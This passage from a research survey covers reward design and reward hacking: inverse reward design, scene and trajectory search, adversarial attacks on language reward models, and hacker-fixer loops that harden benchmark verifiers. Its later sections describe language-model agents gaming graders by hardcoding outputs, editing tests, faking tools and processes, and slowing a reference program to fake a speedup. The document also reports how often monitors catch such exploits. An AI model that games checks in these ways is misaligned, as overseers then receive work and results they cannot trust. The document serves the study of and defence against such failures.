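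Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward:

P(w* | w̃, M₁…Mₙ) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M₁…Mₙ) · P(w*).

The last term is the prior probability, before she wrote anything. The calculation is slow because P(w̃ | w*, M₁…Mₙ) depends on how well w̃ does compared with every other reward she could have written, and each alternative requires planning a new trajectory. In practice, researchers use a sample of alternatives.

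Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the resulting belief to make their robot cautious. It planned for the worst of several rewards drawn from the belief, so it avoided the lava. A robot like this would also avoid good things it had never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to correcting a wrong objective.

### How the program chooses a scene

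He and Dragan's program asks its questions by proposing new scenes:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in one or more starting scenes.
2. The program updates its belief, which consists of 500 sampled rewards, using the formula above.
3. It draws 64 candidate scenes at random.
4. For each candidate, it estimates how much the designer's answer would reduce its uncertainty about the intended reward.
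5. It shows her the scene with the largest expected reduction, and she revises her reward.
6. The program updates its belief again and returns to step 3.

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written H. It is 1 bit when two rewards are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The value of a scene M is its *information gain*,

f(M) = H(belief now) − expected H(belief after her answer on M).

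The expectation should cover every answer the designer might give. To save computation, He and Dragan assume in this step that she would answer with the intended reward.

In this example with invented numbers, a car has to merge into the left lane, and merging early earns 3 points. The designer wrote reward A, which subtracts 1 point for cutting in close to another car, and tested it only on an empty road. Reward B, which subtracts 5 points for cutting in, would have produced the same driving there, so the program assigns A and B equal probability of being what she wants. The table also gives a crowding score, the sum of 1/distance over the nearby cars.

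| Scene | Driving under A | Driving under B | Crowding score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Merges at once | Merges at once | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two cars alongside, 4 m away, leaving no gap | Waits | Waits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| One car in the left lane, 10 m back | Cuts in ahead | Lets it pass | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |

In the last scene, cutting in earns 3 − 1 = 2 points under A and 3 − 5 = −2 under B, while letting the other car pass earns 0 under both. If β is 1 and the designer wants B, she would lose 2 points by her own standard by keeping A, so she switches to B with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.88. If she wants A, she keeps it with the same probability. Whichever reward she chooses therefore ends up with a probability of 88%, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53. In the other two scenes, both rewards lead to the same driving, so her answer provides no information.

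A search for crowded scenes would pick the second scenario, and a search for regret under reward A would find none in any of the scenarios.

The information gain also depends on how many points the designer would lose with the wrong reward. If she lost 0.2 points in the last scene instead of 2, the gain would be less than 0.01 bits. This helps explain why the program often found scenes where the current reward failed, although He and Dragan had not set it to look for failures. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, He and Dragan (2020) describe these edge cases as environments where the currently probable rewards contradict each other.

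The designer can revise her reward so that it works in every scene so far, which He and Dragan call the *joint* mode. In the *independent* mode, she writes a reward for the new scene alone and the program combines it with her earlier ones. The independent mode comes from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which compared the two approaches in user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment took people 51.4% less time on average, and the combined reward had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered.

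### Results with simulated designers

He and Dragan tested the program on a three-lane highway, where the car has to reach the leftmost lane. Two other cars drive at constant speed, and two traffic cones stand in the way. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, which measure speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and driving off the road. The search can vary only the starting positions of the other cars and the cones, which allows about 274,000 scenes. For the final tests, the researchers used a different distribution of scenes, in which the other cars start closer to the autonomous one.

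In the first experiment, a program played the designer, so the researchers could specify an intended reward and measure regret against it. They ran nine rounds from each of six random initial scenes (the appendix mentions five random seeds) and compared choosing the next scene by highest information gain, by highest crowding score, and at random. The crowding score, which they call "difficulty", also counted the cones. They then planned with the average reward in the belief and measured the resulting regret in 500 test scenes.

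Choosing by information gain led to lower regret than either baseline in both modes (p < 0.05). The average reward in the belief also did better than the designer's latest reward taken literally. Scenes chosen by information gain were also the most revealing, as measured by the regret of the probable rewards in each scene divided by those rewards' average regret in deployment.

The experiment was a favourable test for the method because the simulated designer chose her rewards by the same formula that the program inverts, and her intended reward was one of the weighted sums that the program considered. He and Dragan made her less reliable than the program assumed by giving her a smaller β. But real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model doesn't allow for systematic bias. The comparison also used only one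 intended reward.

### The study with robotics experts

Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards for the same car over Zoom. They had ten minutes to get to know the features. They revised their rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods for choosing scenes, and the researchers varied the order of the methods.

The experts had no written version of their intended rewards, so He and Dragan could not calculate regret. Instead they wrote seven rules and counted how often the car broke them:

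- driving above the maximum speed
- driving below the minimum speed, for instance by backing up
- steering or accelerating uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

A program checked each rule at every time step and added up the violations over the drive. The researchers kept the rules out of both the reward and the search. Rewards the experts designed with the information-gain scenes led to the fewest violations on average.

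The experts also watched the car drive under their own rewards in each proposed scene and rated its behaviour on a seven-point scale. By these ratings, scenes with high information gain were stronger edge cases than crowded ones. The earlier workshop paper reported a similar result with 11 features. In that study, He and Dragan played the designer themselves, without knowing which method had produced each scene.

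### Why the most useful scenes looked easy

Some of the scenes with the highest edge-case ratings broke none of the seven rules, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. A rule against collisions does not cover near misses, and none of the rules covered tailgating, which is undesirable in most situations. Stricter rules would not solve this, because good driving sometimes breaks them. For example, braking hard is uncomfortable but justified at the sight of an accident. He and Dragan found such trade-offs difficult to specify in advance, but an expert could recognise bad driving in a particular scene.

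The revealing scenes were not especially crowded either. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. He and Dragan think the experts' earlier revisions had probably already dealt with the problems in dense traffic, and they note that the crowding score tended to pick repetitive scenes. The invented example above suggests another reason. When other cars hem in the autonomous car, it may have only one sensible option, which every plausible reward leads it to take. On an open road it can overtake, cut in or hang back, and its choice depends on the exact weights in the reward.

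A search for rule violations, like the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, would probably have skipped the near misses. But He and Dragan did not run such a search for comparison, so their argument against choosing scenes by violation count rests on these examples. Their main evidence that the experts' rewards improved also comes from violation counts, which they say capture only part of bad driving.

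### Planning costs and missing rewards

To score its candidates, the program has to plan how the car would drive under each of the 500 rewards in each of the 64 scenes, which makes 32,000 planning problems per proposal. He and Dragan solved them in about 4 minutes on a cloud machine because their simple car model let them plan hundreds of short trajectories at once. Planning one at a time, at the speed they report, would take about three and a half hours. If an agent had to learn each policy by reinforcement learning, each proposal would require up to 32,000 training runs. He and Dragan call the naive version of this intractable and leave a more efficient one as an open problem.

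The computation required also limits how many scenes the program can consider. If one scene in a thousand would expose a certain mistake, a random draw of 64 candidates has a 6% chance of including one, and nine such draws together have a 44% chance. Information gain only helps to choose among the scenes that were drawn. He and Dragan suggest optimising the scene's parameters directly instead of sampling at random.

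The intended reward must also be in, or close to, the family of rewards that the program considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. No weighted sum of those values is likely to express what Alice wants. Similarly, a designer in the highway experiments could not have expressed a preference about anything that the six features didn't measure.

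He and Dragan partly address this by letting the designer add a feature when a scene reveals that one is missing. The program then recalculates its belief from all her earlier answers with the new feature included. This helps if she notices the omission, but until then nothing directs the program toward scenes where the missing feature matters. The development scenes also need to cover what the car will encounter after deployment, and He and Dragan acknowledge that the car may otherwise fail in unexpected ways.

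All 14 experts came from the researchers' institution, and they worked on a short merging task in a simple simulator. The study shows that people familiar with robotics can use the proposed scenes to improve a reward, but it does not show whether they could judge longer or more complicated behaviour as easily.

### Asking about rewards in a fixed environment

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) had earlier introduced a method in which the environment stays fixed and the designer compares rewards. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The best choice in her test set is a $7 nonstop flight. The program picks that flight once she has penalised price and stops, so she thinks the work is finished, although she has forgotten about overnight flights.

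Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best one available, which leaves Alice's view of overnight flights unknown. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads the program to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight Alice wants, but her preference for the $8 flight indicates that she dislikes flying overnight.

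The program chooses each question by its information gain. Alice may pick from a small set of rewards or set the weights of a few features while the program holds the rest fixed. Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question with simulated designers, on a flight-shopping task and in a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. When the designer picked from small sets, even randomly chosen ones, regret in new environments fell below that of ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the sets by information gain reduced regret further.

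They also tested the method when the intended reward depended on products of features but every question was about simple weighted sums. It still worked if the program allowed for such products, but if the program assumed a weighted sum, its uncertainty became low while its regret in new environments stayed high. Such a program would stop finding useful questions before it had found the mistake. The same could happen to He and Dragan's program, which also uses its own uncertainty to choose questions.

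Searching takes less computation when the environment is fixed. For questions that offer a set of rewards to choose from, Mindermann and colleagues could plan once for each of 100 candidate rewards and reuse the results, whereas He and Dragan have to plan again for every new scene. However, the answers provide no information about features that the fixed environment lacks. Mindermann and colleagues cite the lava map as a case their method cannot solve and suggest actively choosing environments as a remedy, which He and Dragan later did.

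### Language models that write rewards

Some newer methods use language models to write the reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), for instance, prompts a model to act as a reward engineer and turn a user's preferences into code. Others still rely on questions to the designer. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) helps people turn a task description into a weighted sum of reward terms, then narrows down the weights by asking about their preferences.

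*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called EARS. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Together they write a few features as Python functions and guess the range of values each could take. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes by drawing values from those ranges. It selects a pair on which the reward functions that fit all earlier answers differ most, and asks a person or a language model which outcome is better. The answers determine the weight of each feature.

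EARS resembles He and Dragan's search in asking where plausible rewards conflict, but it never runs the environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two different intended rewards for each. They measured how closely the new reward ranked 500 real trajectories in the same order as the intended one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For insulin dosing, with a language model answering the questions, the average scores were:

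| Intended reward | Description given to the model | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low health risk | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Low health risk | Extremely detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Low treatment cost and risk of death | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Low treatment cost and risk of death | Extremely detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

For the health-risk reward, even an extremely detailed description made little difference to direct prompting, which scored 0.16 without one. These scores are averages of three runs, and those for direct prompting varied widely. EARS was also unreliable for some rewards. With the detailed description, it reached only 0.32 for one of the pandemic rewards and 0.20 for a traffic reward that balances speed against safe distances. With the realistic description of that traffic reward, direct prompting did better.

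No people answered questions in these experiments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not know whether people could reason about made-up outcomes that may be physically impossible. EARS also omits a step that He and Dragan rely on, in which someone watches what an optimiser does with the reward. EARS could generate a question about an outcome like the blocked ramp in Pan and colleagues' merging task only if one of its features happened to measure the delay to the cars behind.

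## Imagined trajectories that expose errors in a learned reward

An older method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), does let a person see what an optimiser would do with the reward. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for *reward models*, which are neural networks that learn a reward from human judgements. A reward model has no short list of features and weights for a designer to inspect, so ReQueST generates imagined trajectories and shows them to a person to find errors before any agent acts on the reward.

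### Imagine, label, retrain

The method has six steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the environment, for instance by acting at random, and train a model that predicts which starting states are likely and what follows each action.
2. Train a first reward model on a few demonstrations that a person has labelled.
3. Use the environment model to build new trajectories that score highly on a search target.
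4. Have the person label each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and return to step 3 until the person is satisfied with it.
6. Let an agent act in the real environment, planning with both models.

The reward model consists of four neural networks, each of which estimates the probability that a step belongs to each class. Each class has a fixed reward. In one experiment, the rewards were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the networks' average estimates for a step are 60% good and 10% unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.4.

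The ideal trajectory to show would be the one whose labels most improve the final agent. Finding it is intractable, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler targets and build a separate trajectory for each. The examples in the table were produced in a racing game after the reward model had finished training.

| Search target | What the search looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Steps that the four networks classify differently | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
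| High predicted reward | The largest total predicted reward | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | The smallest total predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | States far from those already labelled | The car stands still |

Searching for high predicted reward finds gaming because the search optimises the same quantity as the agent will. If the reward model is right, the person confirms that its highest-scoring trajectories are good. If the model overrates some bad behaviour, that behaviour tends to score highest, and the person's label lowers its score in the next version. Regret search under the same reward would miss a perfect exploit, but this search is most likely to find exactly that, and the person, not the reward model, supplies the label.

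### Realistic and revealing trajectories

An unrestricted search would soon produce trajectories that could never happen. ReQueST therefore solves

τ_query = argmax_τ [ J(τ) + λ log p(τ) ],

where J is the search target, p(τ) is the probability that the environment model assigns to the trajectory, and λ sets how much realism counts. In this example with invented numbers, J is the predicted return of a car.

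| Imagined trajectory | J | log p | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive to the target | 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Drive past the target into a far corner | 8 | −3 | 8 | 5 | −22 |
| Car jumps across the map between frames | 12 | −20 | 12 | −8 | −188 |

With λ at 0, the search picks the impossible jump, which a person may not know how to label. With λ at 10, it picks the ordinary drive, from which the reward model learns little. Only the middle setting shows the person that the reward model overrates the far corner.

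The best value of λ differed between experiments. It was 0 in a simple navigation task. In Car Racing, where the states are images, the search did best at λ = ∞, where it chose only the actions and the environment model filled in everything else. The standard optimisation had produced incomprehensible clips in that game even at high values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues also started every imagined drive from a real frame.

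### Navigation and Car Racing

In both experiments, a program took the place of the person and labelled steps according to the true reward. For the baselines, it labelled only real trajectories, which came either from an agent that maximised the current reward model or from random actions.

In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal region in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner during the test, where the trap is in its way. The baselines never encountered the trap in training, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe states. Their agents never completed the task, so their 75% failure rate presumably counts only the runs that ended in the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*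 (2019), an article on the same work, gives the ReQueST agent's crash rate as 0%.

The task also shows how the search corrects gaming. The demonstrations contained neutral states near the start and good ones a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. The first reward model extrapolated that states even further up and to the right were better still. The search for high predicted reward went straight to the upper right corner, where the simulated person labelled the states neutral. After a few more rounds, the search's proposals clustered inside the goal.

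Reddy and colleagues built the navigation task as a sanity check, and it heavily favours their method. They wrote the rules of movement by hand, and each imagined trajectory was a single jump to any point on the map. The search could therefore generate queries about the trap directly, without an environment model that had learned about it. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

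Car Racing is a better test of the whole method, because the environment model had to learn from images and the starting conditions did not change. ReQueST's agent still earned more true reward than the baseline agents, whose training data had few unsafe states and little variety. It also did clearly better than an agent whose labels came from random imagined drives, so the search targets added to the benefit of using imagined drives.

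The researchers then removed one target at a time. In navigation, removing the uncertainty target made the reward model worse, but removing any other target, including high predicted reward, did not. In Car Racing, the low-reward target mattered most because it supplied examples of leaving the road. These results are weak evidence against searching for gaming. For navigation, the researchers measured accuracy over positions spread evenly across the map, so errors that an optimiser would seek out counted no more than others. The uncertainty search may also have produced trajectories similar to those from the high-reward search. Still, these results don't show that the high-reward target was necessary.

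### People as labellers in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated person with paid contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version it can fall off the edge of the arena. In another it must not touch two blocks, because the distance between them determines the reward the environment sends to the agent.

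Twenty contractors explored the arenas for 160 hours in total, producing the data for the environment models. Labelling took only about 10 hours. For each imagined clip of 50 frames, a contractor drew a curve whose height showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips followed random actions. The researchers then dropped the uncertainty and novelty targets and generated 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward they could find and half with the lowest.

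In the arena with open edges, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, and all of its falls came from contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, while ReQueST's agent ate two on average, but the standard agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case. In the task with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely ate any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do this task.

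The study shows that the labelling is practical, but not how much the search helped, because none of the comparisons left out the 200 optimised clips. Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 labelled clips.

The search left out one part of the reward. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent learned to walk up to an apple and turn sharply away, which also made the prediction fall, and it could then turn back and collect the bonus again. The search had optimised only the learned reward, without the bonus, so it could not have shown the contractors this trick. To expose errors like this one, a search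 has to optimise the complete reward that the agent will receive.

### Attacks on language reward models

When a language model answers a single prompt, its response is the whole trajectory, so a search needs no model of the environment. Developers train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

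Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack such rewards. Their method, Adv-RM, uses another reward model as a rough check. The attacker earns

R₁ − k · R₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other one, and k is around 10. It earns this only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target rates as better than usual and the other model rates as terrible.

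Four people then compared the attacks with other responses, without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. Swapping words for synonyms, or training a policy on the reward for too long, succeeded in 13% to 24% of cases. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

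To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an attack as the rejected response, and repeated the search. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Language models trained on the repaired rewards kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although the procedure used three times as much computation as ordinary training. The procedure still misses any error that both reward models share. If both overrate the same bad response, R₂ is high and the attacker gets little reward for producing it.

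### A Hacker and an Auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARA, a method that aims to catch such shared errors with a detector that learns alongside the attacker. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that learns to score highly on a fixed reward model. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small neural network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker earns the reward model's score plus 0.5 · log A, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. A response that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, while one rated 10% likely loses 1.15. This rewards the Hacker for finding exploits that the Auditor does not yet recognise, and the Auditor then trains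 on those exploits.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward R · A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, these estimates would shrink a reward of 10 to 7.9 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model's scores for the two groups were nearly the same, at 0.91 and 0.89.

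Beigi and colleagues tested three familiar kinds of gaming: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing more than necessary, and passing coding tests by hardcoding outputs or changing the tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained reward" means a reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits, with no Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Held-out coding tests passed |
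|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained reward | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Four other defences, including a penalty for drifting from the original model and an average over several reward models, did worse than ARA on every measure. Results for two other language models were similar. The retrained reward resisted gaming better than Adv-RM, which suggests that the Hacker found more relevant exploits. ARA improved on this further by keeping the Auditor active during training. Even so, the policy gamed the coding tests in 18.4% of cases, nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

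### What the Auditor checks against

The Auditor needs labelled examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are the preferred responses from the original preference data, which the researchers also validated with task-specific measures. For exploits, they select from the Hacker's responses with a formula:

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the score gap between the Hacker's response and the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares directions in the reward model's internal activations, and is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred one does. If the rejected response scores 0, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G = (4 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 1. With a C of 0.2, S is 0.8 and the response is a likely exploit. S falls to 0.1 if C is 0.9.

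Both quantities come from the reward model under test and its training data, so the method has no outside check on which responses count as exploits. If the people who ranked the original responses tended to prefer flattery, flattering responses lie in the preferred direction and get a low S. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such failures. Conversely, a response that really is better than the preferred one gets a high score, which raises G, and only C keeps it from counting as an exploit.

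The Auditor seems to learn more than this formula. On a test set built so that genuine responses had low values of C and exploits had high ones, it still ranked a genuine response above an exploit about 79% of the time, compared with 82% on ordinary cases.

The final results are based on stronger evidence than the Auditor's own labels, including known correct answers, reference summaries, held-out coding tests and GPT-4 as a judge of code gaming. Beigi and colleagues don't report having people label exploits. They could use these measures because they knew in advance which three kinds of gaming to look for. Auditors trained on one kind and tested on another scored 75% to 77% when the two kinds were sycophancy and length, but only 55% to 62% when one of them was code gaming. Guessing would score 50%. An Auditor may therefore fail to detect a kind of exploit that its Hacker never found.

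### Errors in the imagined case and in its label

ReQueST can show a person only trajectories that its environment model can generate. If Alice trained that model on maps of dirt and grass, it would be unlikely to produce lava, and changing the search target would not fix that. Reddy and colleagues avoided the problem in a third experiment, with handwritten digits. The reward model's training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the image generator had already been trained on all ten. Rahtz and colleagues found that their agent was still about as safe when they removed every unsafe trajectory from the environment model's data, but they note that this depends on there being nearly unsafe states, such as standing close to the edge. By contrast, a robot carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost at once.

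The environment model can also generate things that are not there. In the 3D arenas, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. When the blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model placed them in arbitrary positions, so the researchers changed the agent's starting position.

These faults affect the labels too. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to give a clip a score of 0 if it was too blurred to read, and the lowest possible score if the agent came too close to the edge. Because the agent plans with the same environment model, a plan that ends in a blur could look safer than one that visibly ends at the edge, although the researchers do not report this happening. They found many badly labelled clips by training a small reward model and checking the clips that it fitted worst. This works for isolated mistakes, but the model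 would fit mistakes that a contractor makes consistently. The researchers also warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise, in which case showing a person the right trajectory would not be enough.

Attacks on language reward models don't have the problem of blurred images, because people can read the actual response, but the results still depend on the judge. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule that required Llama 405B to prefer the same response in both orders. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fooled Llama 405B. A developer who relied on it alone would have concluded that the reward model withstood most of the attacks.

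## Language-model agents that attack and repair automatic graders

Bukharin and colleagues had to retrain a reward model to repair it. Many tasks for language-model agents have a grader that is easier to repair. The agent works at a command line, for instance to fix a program or set up a server, and then ordinary code called a *verifier* tests the result and issues the reward. A developer who knows of an exploit can often block it by editing the verifier. Two papers from 2026, by largely the same researchers, automate this work by having one language model search for exploits and another repair the verifier after each one.

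### How many verifiers accept cheating

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. The models had to pass each task's verifier without doing the work, and could not read the verifier's code. More than 40,000 attempts turned up suspected exploits in 395 tasks. The researchers attacked those tasks again and confirmed exploits in 331 of them.

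A judge model had to separate exploits from honest work, because the attacking models did not always cheat when asked. In the second round of attacks, Claude solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, and Gemini in 38 of 2,163. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed a verifier, the judge classified 3,632, or 75%, as exploits. People reviewed the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no false alarms, but that review could not measure how many exploits the judge had mistaken for honest work.

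Exploits are much easier to spot when the agent writes about them. In a separate experiment, Bercovich and colleagues set a GPT-5.4 monitor so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The monitor caught 82% of exploits from the full logs, 62% after a model removed the agents' explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% from the actions alone. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which describes the same logs, the agents' original reasoning still refers to the instruction to cheat. The 82% figure therefore probably overstates how well such a monitor would catch an agent that cheats unprompted.

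The most common type of exploit, with 2,243 cases, was a program that passes every test but contains no real logic. In 1,071 cases the agent made up the expected output, and in 428 it replaced system tools. One exploit can belong to several types. Many tasks had more than one weakness. In a task about configuring a virtual display, agents passed by using fake software packages, a fake process or a fake display program, so patching one of these weaknesses would have left the other two.

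Two later papers report different totals for the audit. They are *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026). SETA, in the table, is a large collection of automatically generated tasks.

| | April | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
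| Tasks audited | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Tasks with a confirmed exploit | 331 (18%) | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| Of these, from SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Of these, from the other four benchmarks | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with an exploit | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Recorded exploits | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The denominators differ because the benchmarks share 108 tasks, which the June figure counts twice and the other two figures count once. This overlap does not explain the rise to 409, which comes entirely from the benchmarks other than SETA. If the 3,632 exploits are the same ones throughout, they cannot affect more tasks than before, so the researchers must have changed how they counted tasks or used additional evidence. Zeng and colleagues describe the same procedure and the same three models, and give no reason for the increase. About 15% is therefore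 a safer figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 than 53%, which remains unexplained. Both figures describe an old version of the benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that the maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review.

### Attack, repair, check

Zhong and colleagues call their method a *hacker-fixer loop*. It uses three agents, a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The solver first attempts the unmodified task up to four times, and the researchers drop any task that it cannot solve. Each round then has three steps:

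1. *Attack.* The hacker tries up to three times to earn full reward without doing the task. After a failed attempt, it receives a summary of what it tried and how the verifier responded.
2. *Repair.* The fixer reads the successful exploit and edits the verifier or the task's environment to block it. It cannot change the task's instructions. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it can say so and leave the verifier alone.
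3. *Check.* The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The next attack targets the repaired verifier. The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds.

Like the Hacker in ARA, this hacker searches for behaviour that scores highly. The solver is there to stop the fixer from succeeding trivially with a verifier that rejects everything, which nobody could exploit.

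### An attacker that can read the verifier

Zhong and colleagues let the hacker in their loop read the verifier's code, although an agent under evaluation normally sees only its task. They wanted a weak model to find flaws that a stronger one might later find without seeing the code. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, while the attackers in the final tests were the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

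One exploit from KernelBench shows the benefit of giving hackers access to the code. In this benchmark, an agent writes a faster version of a program for a graphics processor, and its score is the reference program's running time divided by that of its own program. A hacker with access to the code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers in the loop used this exploit twice. No attacker found it in 49 attempts without the code, although the task description gave the scoring formula.

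The loop also shares patches between tasks. All KernelBench tasks use the same grading code, so an exploit that falsifies the timer works on all of them, and without sharing, 100 separate fixers would each have to write the same patch. Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a common store. A fixer adds a patch to the store if it would help other tasks too, and the fixers for those tasks copy it into their own verifiers. In the final verifier for the matrix multiplication task, all the surviving patches came from other tasks, 13 in total.

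On KernelBench, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 76% to 0% after the repairs, and Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. The researchers also gave Gemini descriptions of 15 published exploits, and its success rate with those fell from 62% to 0%. But all of these tests used one task's verifier, and the researchers generated the attacks once and rescored the same submissions on each version of the verifier. They argue that fresh attacks would have been no different, because the attackers never see the verifier or learn whether they passed. That holds for a single evaluation, but an agent in training receives its reward after each attempt and could adapt to a repaired verifier in ways that this experiment did not test.

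Terminal Bench is harder because its tasks have less in common. Across 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%, counting every attack that passed. Excluding attempts that a judge found had really solved the task, it fell from 31.5% to 12.7%. Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment without code access and without shared patches. The first column below pools the original verifiers' results from all three runs, so it differs slightly from the figures above.

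| | Original verifiers | Code access only | Shared patches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints that pass | 42.3% | 24.0% | 22.3% | 16.9% |
| Attacks with a published exploit as a hint that pass | 51.6% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 39.5% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 79.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 64.8% |

In the run without code access, the repairs did nothing to stop the published exploits. The hackers never tried exploits of this type, so the fixers never wrote patches against them. The full loop blocked more attacks than any other setup, but it also rejected more honest work.

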